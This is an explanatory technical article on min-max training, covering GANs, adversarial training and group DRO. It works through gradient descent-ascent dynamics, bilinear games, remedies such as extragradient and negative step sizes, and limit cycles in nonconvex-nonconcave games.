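# Optimization dynamics and instability of nonconvex-nonconcave min-max training

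## Min-max training and what counts as a solution

Min-max training fits a machine learning model to the worst case instead of the average case. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until a loss, a number that measures error, is small on the training data. Min-max training adds a second set of variables and pushes them the other way, towards a larger loss, so that the model has to do well against whatever those variables become. In symbols, the problem is

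min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

The player x that minimizes f is the learner, and the player y that maximizes f is the adversary. The term "player" comes from game theory, where the mathematician John von Neumann studied min-max problems in 1928. In machine learning, both players are lists of numbers that a training program adjusts. The order of the min and max matters because the learner chooses x first, and the adversary then chooses the y that makes f largest for that x.

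### Three uses of the objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing samples, such as images, that resemble a dataset. It trains two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The objective is

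V = average of log D(real sample) + average of log(1 − D(generated sample)).

The discriminator is the adversary, because training it to tell real data from fake raises V. The generator is the learner, and training it lowers V. If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can achieve a lower V against the best discriminator.

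In adversarial training the learner is a classifier and the adversary tampers with its inputs. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the defence as a min-max problem, in which the network's weights are chosen to minimize the average, over training examples, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of each example can cause. The allowed perturbations might be those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and y is a collection of perturbations, one for each example. The formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network. In practice an approximate attack replaces the exact maximum, which weakens the guarantee.

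Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses min-max training to protect subpopulations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of 4,795 bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and only 56 appear over land. A classifier can score well on average by relying on the background and still fail on those 56. In group DRO, the adversary chooses one non-negative weight per group, with the weights summing to one, and f is the weighted sum of the groups' losses. The adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the learner minimizes the highest group loss.

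The adversary can therefore be anything from a whole neural network to a few weights. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have more recently applied the same objective to large language models.

### Gradient descent-ascent

The usual method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). The gradient of f with respect to x, written ∇x f, points in the direction in which f rises fastest as x changes. The learner steps against its gradient and the adversary steps along its own. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, set out the two standard versions, where α and β are the learning rates (step sizes) of learner and adversary:

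| Version | Learner's step | Adversary's step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | new x = x − α ∇x f(x, y) | new y = y + β ∇y f(x, y) |
| Alternating | new x = x − α ∇x f(x, y) | new y = y + β ∇y f(new x, y) |

Simultaneous and alternating gradient descent-ascent differ only in whether the adversary's update uses the learner's old or new parameters. Suppose the learner minimizes f = −x² + 5xy − y² over x while the adversary maximizes it over y, both starting at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The learner's gradient is −2x + 5y = 3, so x drops to 0.7 in both versions. In the simultaneous version, the adversary uses the old x, so its gradient is 5x − 2y = 3 and y rises to 1.3. In the alternating version, it uses x = 0.7, so its gradient is 1.5 and y rises only to 1.15. Differences like this compound over thousands of steps.

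Lee and colleagues note that alternating updates are the more natural choice in practice, since a discriminator should respond to what the generator currently produces. Goodfellow and colleagues took k discriminator steps for every generator step, and used k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would be closer to the formula, but they ruled it out because it would take too much computation and lead to overfitting on finite data. The learning rates can also differ, and their ratio β/α, the timescale ratio, has a large effect.

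### Convex, concave and neither

A smooth function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines, like a bowl, and concave if its graph never rises above them, like a dome. Any point where a convex function has zero slope is a global minimum, so following the slope downhill cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. Min-max problems are easier when f is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. Under mild conditions, it then doesn't matter which player moves first, and well-chosen variants of GDA find a solution efficiently, though plain GDA can still fail.

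The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. If two hidden units in a network with one hidden layer are swapped, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, so the loss is the same at both settings of the weights. Halfway between these settings, the two units are identical, so the network in effect has one fewer unit and its loss is usually higher. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

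For a GAN this argument applies to both players. Goodfellow and colleagues could prove convergence when the generator's probability distribution is optimized directly, because V is convex in that distribution, but they acknowledged that representing it with a neural network "introduces multiple critical points in parameter space". In adversarial training the adversary changes the input rather than the weights, but the loss of a deep network is not concave in its input either. Mądry and colleagues describe the outer problem as non-convex and the inner problem as non-concave.

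Group DRO is the exception. Its f is a weighted sum, so it is linear, and therefore concave, in the adversary's weights. Only the learner's side is hard. Bernasconi and colleagues note that when f is concave in the adversary's variables, known algorithms reach a local solution in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the dimension and the accuracy. There is no such guarantee for the nonconvex-nonconcave case, where f is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

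### Why the loss stops measuring progress

Ordinary neural network training is also nonconvex, and it mostly works, partly because the loss measures progress. A gradient step with a small step size α changes the loss by about −α times the squared length of the gradient, which is never positive. Noise and overly large steps can raise the loss, but it generally falls, and a lower loss means a better fit.

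With two players the same calculation gives a change in f of about

−α (length of ∇x f)² + β (length of ∇y f)²,

which can have either sign. If f falls, the learner may have improved or the adversary may have become worse. If f stays flat, training may have finished, or the two players may be cancelling each other out. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes how the players in a GAN can "repeatedly undo each others' progress without arriving anywhere useful".

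The max function, Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), measures the learner's progress by giving the loss at x under the adversary's best response. The min-max problem is to minimize Φ, but computing Φ at even a single x requires fully solving the adversary's problem. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, showed that if a procedure can do this to within a small error, alternating it with ordinary descent steps for the learner leads to points where Φ is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on how inexact the procedure is. No such procedure is guaranteed in general when the adversary's problem is nonconcave.

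An approximation is still useful as a diagnostic. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) estimated Φ by freezing the generator at a given moment, training the discriminator further against it on separate data, and recording the resulting loss. They also froze the discriminator and trained the generator against it. The difference between the two results is the duality gap, which is zero when neither network can improve against the other. In one test, a GAN had collapsed to drawing a single class of handwritten digit. The gap's curve was flat, as it would be for a finished model, but it stayed above zero. If the extra training fails to find the worst opponent, the estimated gap is smaller than the true one.

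### Stationary points, Nash equilibria and minimax points

Since the value of f alone does not show when training is done, we need a definition of a solution. The weakest in common use is the stationary point, where neither player can improve to first order by a small move. Without constraints, this means that ∇x f and ∇y f are both zero. GDA stops moving at such points, so they are a natural target, but they can be very bad solutions. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which an adversary picks a label u between −5 and 5 to maximize a regression loss. The loss is ½(x − u)² plus a term in x that vanishes at x = 0. At x = 0 and u = 0, both slopes are zero, but the loss is 0, its minimum over u. Choosing u = 5 would raise it to 25/2.

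A Nash equilibrium is more demanding. It is a point (a, b) where neither player gains by changing its own choice alone:

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b) for every x and y.

A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the same condition only for nearby x and y. Even some very simple games have no equilibrium. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives the example f = (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The learner gains by matching the adversary and the adversary gains by moving away, so at every point at least one of them can do better by moving.

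Jin and colleagues argued that Nash equilibrium is the wrong idea for most machine learning because it describes players who choose at the same moment. In a GAN or in adversarial training, the model is chosen first and the adversary responds. The solution for such a sequential game is a global minimax point (a, b), where a minimizes Φ and b is the adversary's best response to a, the choice of y that maximizes f(a, y). For (x − y)², the max function is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¼. If the adversary had to move first, the learner would match its choice and have a loss of 0.

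Global minimax points always exist when f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. But they are hard to compute, and gradient methods may be unable to stay at them. In the same game, x = ½ and y = 1 is a global minimax point, but the learner's gradient there is −1, so GDA would push x up towards 1. The point is a solution because the adversary would respond to a larger x by jumping to y = 0, but GDA's small steps do not make that jump.

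Jin and colleagues therefore defined a local version. The learner's choice a and the adversary's choice b form a local minimax point if b is a local maximum of f(a, y) and, for every small enough radius, a is a local minimum of the highest loss the adversary can reach within that radius of b. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as the learner doing robust optimization on an infinitesimal scale while the adversary follows. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but not every local minimax point is a local Nash equilibrium.

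The function f = −x² + 5xy − y², which Jin and colleagues used as an illustration, has a stationary point at the origin that is not even a local Nash equilibrium. Both gradients are zero there, and f = 0. But if the adversary stays at y = 0, the loss is −x², so the learner can lower it by moving away from x = 0. At x = 0.1, for example, the loss is −0.01.

Now let the adversary respond. For a given x, setting the gradient 5x − 2y to zero gives the best response y = 2.5x, and substituting it gives

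Φ(x) = −x² + 12.5x² − 6.25x² = 5.25x².

When the learner moves to 0.1, the adversary now responds with y = 0.25, and the loss is 0.0525. Any move away from zero increases the loss once the adversary has responded, so the origin is a local minimax point and, in this example, also a global one.

For smooth functions of two numbers, second derivatives, which measure curvature, give a quick test. Let fxx and fyy be the curvature in each player's own variable and fxy the interaction between them. A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if fxx > 0 and fyy < 0. It is a local minimax point if fyy < 0 and fxx − fxy²/fyy > 0. At the origin, fxx = −2, fyy = −2 and fxy = 5, so fxx − fxy²/fyy = −2 + 12.5 = 10.5, which is the curvature of Φ. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium because the learner's own curvature is negative, but it is a local minimax point because the interaction with the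 adversary outweighs that curvature. Whether GDA settles there depends on the two learning rates.

Jin and colleagues also found functions that have no local minimax points. Researchers have not agreed on one target. Daskalakis and colleagues look for approximate local equilibria of the simultaneous game, while Dong and colleagues look for plain stationary points. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, look for stationary points of Φ, arguing that practitioners want the robust classifier and have no use for the adversarial noise. This seems the most sensible criterion for training a model, because the model is what gets deployed, but applying it requires finding the worst y.

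### Four ways training can fail

Training can cycle: the learner and adversary move around a loop, and neither the loss nor the parameters settle, even though a good solution may lie inside the loop. Training can also diverge, with updates growing until the parameters go to infinity or reach the edge of their allowed range. In the simple game f = xy, simultaneous GDA diverges and alternating GDA cycles.

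Stalling at a poor point is harder to notice because the gradients are close to zero and the curves are flat. The adversary may still be far from its best response, as in the label example, or the generator may produce only one digit.

All of these definitions describe f as the training data define it, so they don't cover the remaining failure, in which a model solves the training problem but still fails on new data. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train a classifier on a dataset of celebrity faces until it labelled every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 94.7% on average but 41.1% on the worst-off group, the same worst-group accuracy as a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

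## The bilinear game: gradient descent-ascent circles or diverges

The game f = xy is about the simplest on which gradient descent-ascent fails. The learner controls the number x and the adversary controls the number y. The function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x for any fixed y and linear in y for any fixed x. It is therefore convex in x and concave in y, so a difficult loss surface cannot be the cause of the failure. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, point out that the game is also a tiny GAN. The real data are always 0, the generator always outputs x, and the discriminator scores a sample by multiplying it by y. The difference between the scores of the real and generated samples is xy, up to a sign.

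The solution is the origin. At x = 0 the loss is 0 whatever the adversary does, and at any other x the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large. The origin is also a Nash equilibrium and the only stationary point, so all the definitions of a solution give the same point, but GDA does not converge to it.

### Circles and spirals

The learner's gradient is y and the adversary's is x. If both players move continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y changes at the rate x. The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², then changes at the rate

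2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0.

The players therefore move around a circle. When x and y are both positive, the learner lowers x until it becomes negative. The adversary then does better with a negative y, so it lowers y, and once y is negative the learner raises x again.

A training program takes finite steps. Each step of simultaneous GDA follows the tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it. With step size h for both players, the new squared distance is

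(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

With h = 0.1, 100 steps multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 and the distance by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it. A run of 1,000 steps with h = 0.01 rotates through about the same angle and still ends about 5% farther from the equilibrium than it started.

In alternating GDA the adversary uses the learner's new x. The terms that pushed the players outwards now cancel over each round, and a slightly different quantity stays exactly constant:

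x² + y² − hxy.

For h below 2, this describes an ellipse. With h = 0.1, a run that starts at (1, 0) always stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 from the origin. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that the iterates stay bounded and cycle in bilinear zero-sum games in general. Alternation prevents divergence, but it does not make the iterates converge to the equilibrium.

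### Rotation as imaginary eigenvalues

Simultaneous GDA on this game multiplies the pair (x, y) by the same matrix at every step:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| new x | 1 | −h |
| new y | h | 1 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 + ih and 1 − ih. Their magnitude, √(1 + h²), is the factor by which the distance grows at each step, as found above. Because they are complex, each step also rotates the players by about h radians when h is small.

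The matrix is the identity minus h times the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of the two players' gradients (with the adversary's sign reversed). In ordinary minimization the Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. Near a minimum with positive curvature these eigenvalues are positive, and a small enough step shrinks the distance to the minimum in every direction. For xy the Jacobian's eigenvalues are i and −i, so the matrix has eigenvalues 1 ± ih, whose magnitude √(1 + h²) is greater than 1 for any nonzero h.

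Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues call games with purely imaginary eigenvalues purely adversarial and games with positive real eigenvalues purely cooperative, and were interested in the range between. There GDA can converge, but the rotation forces it to take small steps. Consider

f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y²,

which adds a little curvature of the helpful kind for each player. The eigenvalues are μ ± i, and simultaneous GDA converges only if h is below 2μ/(1 + μ²). For μ = 0.01 that limit is about 0.02. Even with the best constant step, halving the distance takes almost 14,000 steps.

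### Using the gradient at the next point

Since a step along the tangent always lands outside the circle, one remedy is to take the gradient from further along the path, where it points slightly inwards. The proximal point method does this exactly. It uses the gradient at the point where the step will land:

new x = x − h (new y), new y = y + h (new x).

Solving these two equations gives the point that a GDA step would reach, with both coordinates divided by 1 + h²:

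new x = (x − hy)/(1 + h²), new y = (y + hx)/(1 + h²).

The squared distance is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 + h²) at each step, so it shrinks for any step size h. For a neural network, the equations have no simple solution, and solving them numerically at every step would itself be a training problem.

Extragradient, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, replaces the exact solution with a trial step. It takes an ordinary GDA step, computes the gradients there, goes back to the starting point and makes the real step with the new gradients. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). There the learner's gradient is 0.1 and the adversary's is 1, so the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), whose squared distance from the origin is 0.9901. In general

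new x = (1 − h²)x − hy, new y = (1 − h²)y + hx,

and the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴. This is below 1 for any h between 0 and 1, and smallest at h = 1/√2, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived both factors to compare the methods. Since 1/(1 + h²) = 1 − h² + h⁴ − h⁶ + …, extragradient agrees with the proximal point method up to a term in h⁶.

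The price is two gradient computations per step. Optimistic GDA needs only one because it predicts the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just changed by some amount, the method assumes that it will change by the same amount again, which gives the update

new x = x − 2h ∇x f(current point) + h ∇x f(previous point),
new y = y + 2h ∇y f(current point) − h ∇y f(previous point).

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that both methods can be analysed as approximations of the proximal point method. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) brought the optimistic update to GANs and proved that, in a bilinear game, its last iterate (the parameters after the final step) ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponentially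 fast convergence, with a step size that does not depend on the required accuracy.

Negative momentum is another way to stabilize the game. Ordinary momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, which speeds up minimization but drives the players of this game further outwards. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues made β negative, so that each step partly undoes the one before, and described the effect as friction that damps the oscillation. They proved that this method converges on bilinear games only if the players alternate their updates. Simultaneous updates diverge for every β.

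The table compares the methods on xy, starting at distance 1 with h = 0.1. Optimistic GDA begins with one ordinary GDA step, and negative momentum uses β = −½. The factors for these two methods are approximations for small h.

| Method | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps | Gradient computations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 + h² | 1.64 | 1 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 on average | about 1 | 1 |
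| Proximal point | 1/(1 + h²) | 0.61 | solves an equation |
| Extragradient | 1 − h² + h⁴ | 0.61 | 2 |
| Optimistic GDA | about 1 − h² | 0.61 | 1 |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum | about 1 − 0.3h² | 0.86 | 1 |

All the gains are of order h², while the rotation is of order h. In 100 steps the players circle the origin more than one and a half times and get about 40% closer to it.

### Averaging the iterates

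Players that circle a solution have that solution as their average position. For alternating GDA on xy this takes one line to prove. Each of the adversary's steps adds h times the new x to y, so after T steps

average of x = (final y − initial y)/(hT).

The orbit is bounded, so the numerator is too, and the average approaches zero as 1/T. With h = 0.1 and 1,000 steps from distance 1, the average of x is at most about 0.02. The same argument works for y. In simultaneous GDA with a constant step, y grows exponentially, so the numerator does too, and Gidel, Berard and colleagues showed that the average diverges.

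Averaging also works when the players choose from bounded sets. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, each player assigns probabilities to a fixed list of moves, and the loss is bilinear in the two players' probabilities. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average iterate of alternating GDA approaches equilibrium at the rate 1/T if some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. For games without such an equilibrium, it proves the 1/T rate only locally. The known rate for simultaneous GDA is 1/√T.

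Averaging also helps in convex-concave games that aren't bilinear, because of Jensen's inequality. If f is convex in x, the loss at the average x is no higher than the average of the losses, for any fixed y. If f is concave in y, the loss at the average y is no lower than the average of the losses, for any fixed x. The duality gap of the average point is therefore at most the average gap along the run. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) notes that this argument fails, and the benefit of averaging is lost, when the problem is not convex-concave.

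For neural networks, averaging the weights instead of the outputs can cause a large error. Suppose a model's output is the square of its single weight, and training swings the weight between 1 and 3. The outputs are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the average weight of 2 gives an output of 4. If 5 is the solution, averaging the weights misses it. The same can happen in a larger network if training swings between two weight settings that differ only in the order of the hidden units.

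Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which each player's parameters pass through a nonlinear function before entering a bilinear game. In continuous time, they found that quantities like x² + y² are conserved and that the players cycle or keep returning close to where they began. With finite steps, these quantities grow. Averaging over time still recovers the solution in some cases, but the average has to be a probability distribution over parameter settings. This would mean saving many versions of the model and picking one at random for each use, which takes a lot of storage for a large network. Still, averaging the weights instead has helped in some GANs.

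### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, showed that plain GDA can converge on xy if the step sizes are chosen differently. Until recently, the usual view was that it needed some addition, such as a trial step or momentum. In their schedule for bilinear games, the learner's step sizes are h, −h, h, −h and so on, while the adversary's are −h, h, −h, h. At each step, one player moves the wrong way, with either the learner raising the loss or the adversary lowering it.

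Two steps from (x, y), with both players using the same point each time, give:

after step 1: x − hy and y − hx
after step 2: (x − hy) + h(y − hx) = (1 − h²)x and (y − hx) + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y.

Over the two steps, the terms of order h cancel and both coordinates are multiplied by 1 − h². From (1, −1) with h = 0.1, the first step moves outwards to (1.1, −1.1) and the second moves back to (0.99, −0.99). After 100 steps the distance to the origin is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of its initial value, about the same as with extragradient but with one gradient computation per step instead of two. The points also stop rotating around the origin, because every second one lies on a straight line to it.

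Shugart and Altschuler proved that gradient descent-ascent converges on the bilinear game only if the step sizes are sometimes negative, differ between the two players and vary over time. If the learner's step size is α and the adversary's is β, the update matrix has determinant 1 + αβ, so one step multiplies the area of any region of starting points by that factor. For every starting point to converge to the origin, the area must shrink to zero, which requires αβ to be negative at some steps.

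- With no negative steps, αβ is never negative, so the area never shrinks.
- With equal steps for both players, the determinant is 1 + α², which is never below 1, even if α is negative.
- With constant steps, the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(αβ). If αβ is positive, both have magnitude above 1. If αβ is negative, they are the real numbers 1 ± √|αβ|, and one of them is above 1.

The last of these also shows that giving the adversary a larger constant learning rate than the learner does not make GDA converge on this game, although it does help on others.

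A pair of these steps is equivalent to one step of ordinary gradient descent, with step size h², on half the squared length of the gradient of f. For f = xy, that function is ½(x² + y²), and both players descend it. This objective is a good one when every stationary point is a solution, but in a nonconvex-nonconcave problem, descending it could lead to a stationary point that is a very poor solution.

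The schedule also fails on games whose gradients are not linear. For smooth convex-concave problems, Shugart and Altschuler used a variant that flips a coin for each pair of steps to decide which player steps backwards. The expected movement then combines an ordinary GDA step with the new inward step.

### What gradient noise does to extragradient

Training programs estimate gradients from small random batches of data, so every gradient has some error. In ordinary minimization a smaller step size reduces the effect of this noise, because the pull towards the minimum is proportional to h and the added variance to h². On xy, extragradient's pull on the squared distance is itself only of order h². Suppose that every gradient evaluation has an independent error with mean zero and mean squared length s². Then one step gives

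expected new squared distance = (1 − h² + h⁴)(old squared distance) + (h² + h⁴)s².

The two effects balance at a squared distance of s²(1 + h²)/(1 − h²), which is about s² for every small h. Reducing the step size makes the players approach this distance more slowly but doesn't bring them closer to the solution.

One remedy is to make the trial step longer than the real step. With a trial step of size γ and a real step of size η, the pull is about 2γη − η² and the noise is still about η²s², so a large ratio γ/η makes the remaining error small. Earlier research had shown that, with suitable step sizes, this rule makes the last iterate converge with probability one if the two steps use independent random batches. In *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Yoon and Loizou (2026) constructed a game on which the same rule diverges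 with probability one if both steps use the same batch, which needs fewer samples per iteration.

Their two-sample example suggests why. The average game is xy, but one sample adds a term (ρ/2)(x² − y²) and the other subtracts it. The trial step's correction applies a sample's Jacobian twice. With independent batches, the contributions of ρ and −ρ cancel on average. With a shared batch, both are squared, so they average to an outward push of ρ² against an inward pull of 1. The correction, which is meant to stabilize training, therefore destabilizes it when ρ is greater than 1. However, Yoon and Loizou found games where, with equal trial and real steps, independent batches are unstable and a shared batch converges.

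Another option is to add curvature to the objective. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, added (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)y², with a small τ, and ran stochastic extragradient or optimistic GDA on the result. The eigenvalues then have a positive real part, so the pull is proportional to h again and smaller steps reduce the noise. The altered game has a slightly different solution, which limits how large τ can be. With the best balance, the duality gap of the last iterate falls as T^(−1/4) if the number of steps T is known in advance, and as T^(−1/5) if it isn't. The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7), from Abe and colleagues in 2025.

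Reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps at a rate of T^(−1/4) and 10 million times as many at T^(−1/7), but only 100 times as many at the T^(−1/2) rate of averaged iterates. With noisy gradients, the average therefore has the best guarantee, but it is also the least useful iterate for a neural network.

### Guarantees for convex-concave problems

With exact gradients, the remedies work on all smooth convex-concave problems, but the guarantees are weaker than the exponential convergence on xy because players can interact strongly in some directions and weakly in others. If f = a·xy with a small a, extragradient shrinks the squared distance by a factor of only about 1 − h²a² per step. The gradient's length is a times the distance, so after T steps it is roughly a(1 − h²a²)^(T/2). For any T, choosing a of order 1/(h√T) leaves the gradient's length of order 1/√T, so a guarantee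 for every bilinear game cannot be better than that.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*, showed that varying the step size improves this. Their schedule takes mostly short steps, with an occasional very long one to make progress in the weakly interacting directions. On bilinear games, the gradient at the last iterate shrinks at a rate of nearly T^(−2/3). If the trial and real steps also have different sizes, the rate is nearly 1/T, the best possible for a method that uses only gradients.

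Until 2026, negative momentum lagged behind rival methods because its existing convergence proofs did not cover convex-concave problems in general. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) gives a proof that does, using alternating updates, β = −½ and a step size of 1/(5L), where L bounds how quickly the gradients of f can change. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over T steps, falls as 1/T, so some point along the run is guaranteed to have a small gradient without any averaging of parameters.

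The next table gives the number of steps each method needs to bring the squared gradient length below a small ε, ignoring constant factors. It draws on comparisons by Shugart and Altschuler and by Shugart and colleagues. The last column is for problems in which each player's own curvature is at least μ, with κ = L/μ.

| Method | Convex-concave | With curvature of at least μ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | no convergence in general | κ² log(1/ε) |
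| Alternating GDA | no convergence in general | κ^1.5 log(1/ε) |
| Extragradient, optimistic GDA | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |
| GDA with negative step sizes | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |

For κ = 100, the factors in the last column are 10,000, 1,000 and 100. The 1/ε entries are not optimal, since anchored variants of extragradient, which also pull each iterate slightly back towards the starting point, need only about 1/√ε steps. All of these results depend on f being convex in x and concave in y, and the same methods can fail on slightly altered versions of xy.

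## Attracting cycles and query lower bounds in nonconvex-nonconcave games

In continuous time, GDA on f = xy circles the solution at its starting distance. No circle attracts the players, so even a tiny correction, such as extragradient's trial step, determines whether they drift inwards or outwards. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) showed that adding a small term to f can override such corrections. The term creates a limit cycle, a closed loop that training approaches from either side and then follows. Extragradient ends up on the same loop as GDA.

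### A limit cycle close to the bilinear game

Their near-bilinear game is

f = xy + e(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where e is a small positive number. The extra term rewards the adversary for moving y away from 0 until it reaches 1 or −1, and penalizes it for going further. The curvature in y is e(1 − 3y²), which is positive near y = 0, so f is not concave in y. It is still linear in x, so only the adversary's side has become harder. The learner's gradient is y and the adversary's is x + e(y − y³), so the origin is the only stationary point.

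If both players move continuously, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

x(−y) + y(x + e(y − y³)) = e(y² − y⁴).

The terms from xy cancel, as they did in the bilinear game, and only the new term is left. When e is small, the players still move almost in a circle, so the long-run drift is the average of this rate over one turn. On a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The average rate is therefore

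e(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8) = ½e r²(1 − ¾r²).

This is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above 4/3. Players inside that circle spiral outwards, players outside it spiral inwards, and both approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15. The approach is slow for small e. With e = 0.01, the remaining gap shrinks by about 6% per turn.

The max function Φ is much larger at the ends of the cycle than at x = 0, the learner's best choice. At x = 0, the adversary's best responses are y = 1 and y = −1, and Φ(0) = e/4, or 0.025 for e = 0.1. On the cycle, x swings between about −1.15 and 1.15, and Φ is about 2.2 at either end. GDA cannot stay at x = 0 with the adversary at ±1, because the learner's gradient at those points is ±1. At the origin, where both gradients vanish, the adversary is at a local minimum of its own payoff, and the game has no local minimax point.

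### Why the remedies end up on the same cycle

On xy, extragradient with step size h multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − h² per step. If time advances by h at each step, this is an inward pull at the rate h. In the near-bilinear game the pull competes with the drift from the extra term, and for small h and e the squared distance changes at the rate

r²(e − ¾e r² − h).

For simultaneous GDA, the sign of h is reversed. With e = 0.1 and h = 0.01, extragradient settles at a squared radius of about 1.2 and GDA at about 1.47. Extragradient reaches the origin only if h is larger than e. If a training run shrinks its step size to average out gradient noise, h will eventually fall below e, however small e is.

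Hsieh and colleagues proved a general version of this. They wrote each method as a step along the GDA direction plus an error. Extragradient's error is the difference between the gradients at the trial point and at the current point, which is at most a constant times the step size. As the steps shrink, the errors vanish and every method tracks the same continuous-time motion. An attractor of that motion is a bounded set that the players approach from every nearby starting point. The theorem covers GDA, the proximal point method, extragradient, optimistic GDA and a method that estimates gradients from function values alone. Each converges to a given attractor with any desired probability below one if it starts close enough and its steps are small enough, shrink at a suitable rate and add up to infinity. The theorem still covers the gradient methods if the players alternate, if the adversary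 takes several steps for each of the learner's, or if the program keeps a moving average of the parameters. The methods behave so differently on the game xy because it has no bounded attractor.

The theorem does not cover constant steps, but in simulations with a step size of 0.01, GDA and extragradient also hovered around the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues also tried methods that use second derivatives. Of these, only consensus optimization, which adds descent on the squared length of the gradient, escaped the cycle in the near-bilinear game. Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter, also tended to leave the cycle, and both methods ended at the origin. There, x = 0 is the right choice for the learner, but the adversary does as badly as it can locally.

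### A cycle that shields a stable point

The second game of Hsieh and colleagues, later known as Forsaken, is

f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The game's only stationary point is near x = 0.08, y = 0.41. The learner's own curvature there is about 0.46 and pulls the players towards the point. The adversary's curvature is about 0.37 but has the wrong sign, so it pushes them away. The pull is slightly stronger, so GDA with small steps converges if it starts nearby.

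Farther out, on the circle x² + y² = 1.3, the players move outwards at every point, and on x² + y² = 4 they move inwards at every point, so a run that enters the ring between the two circles never leaves it. The ring contains no stationary point, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for motion in the plane implies that the players approach a closed loop there.

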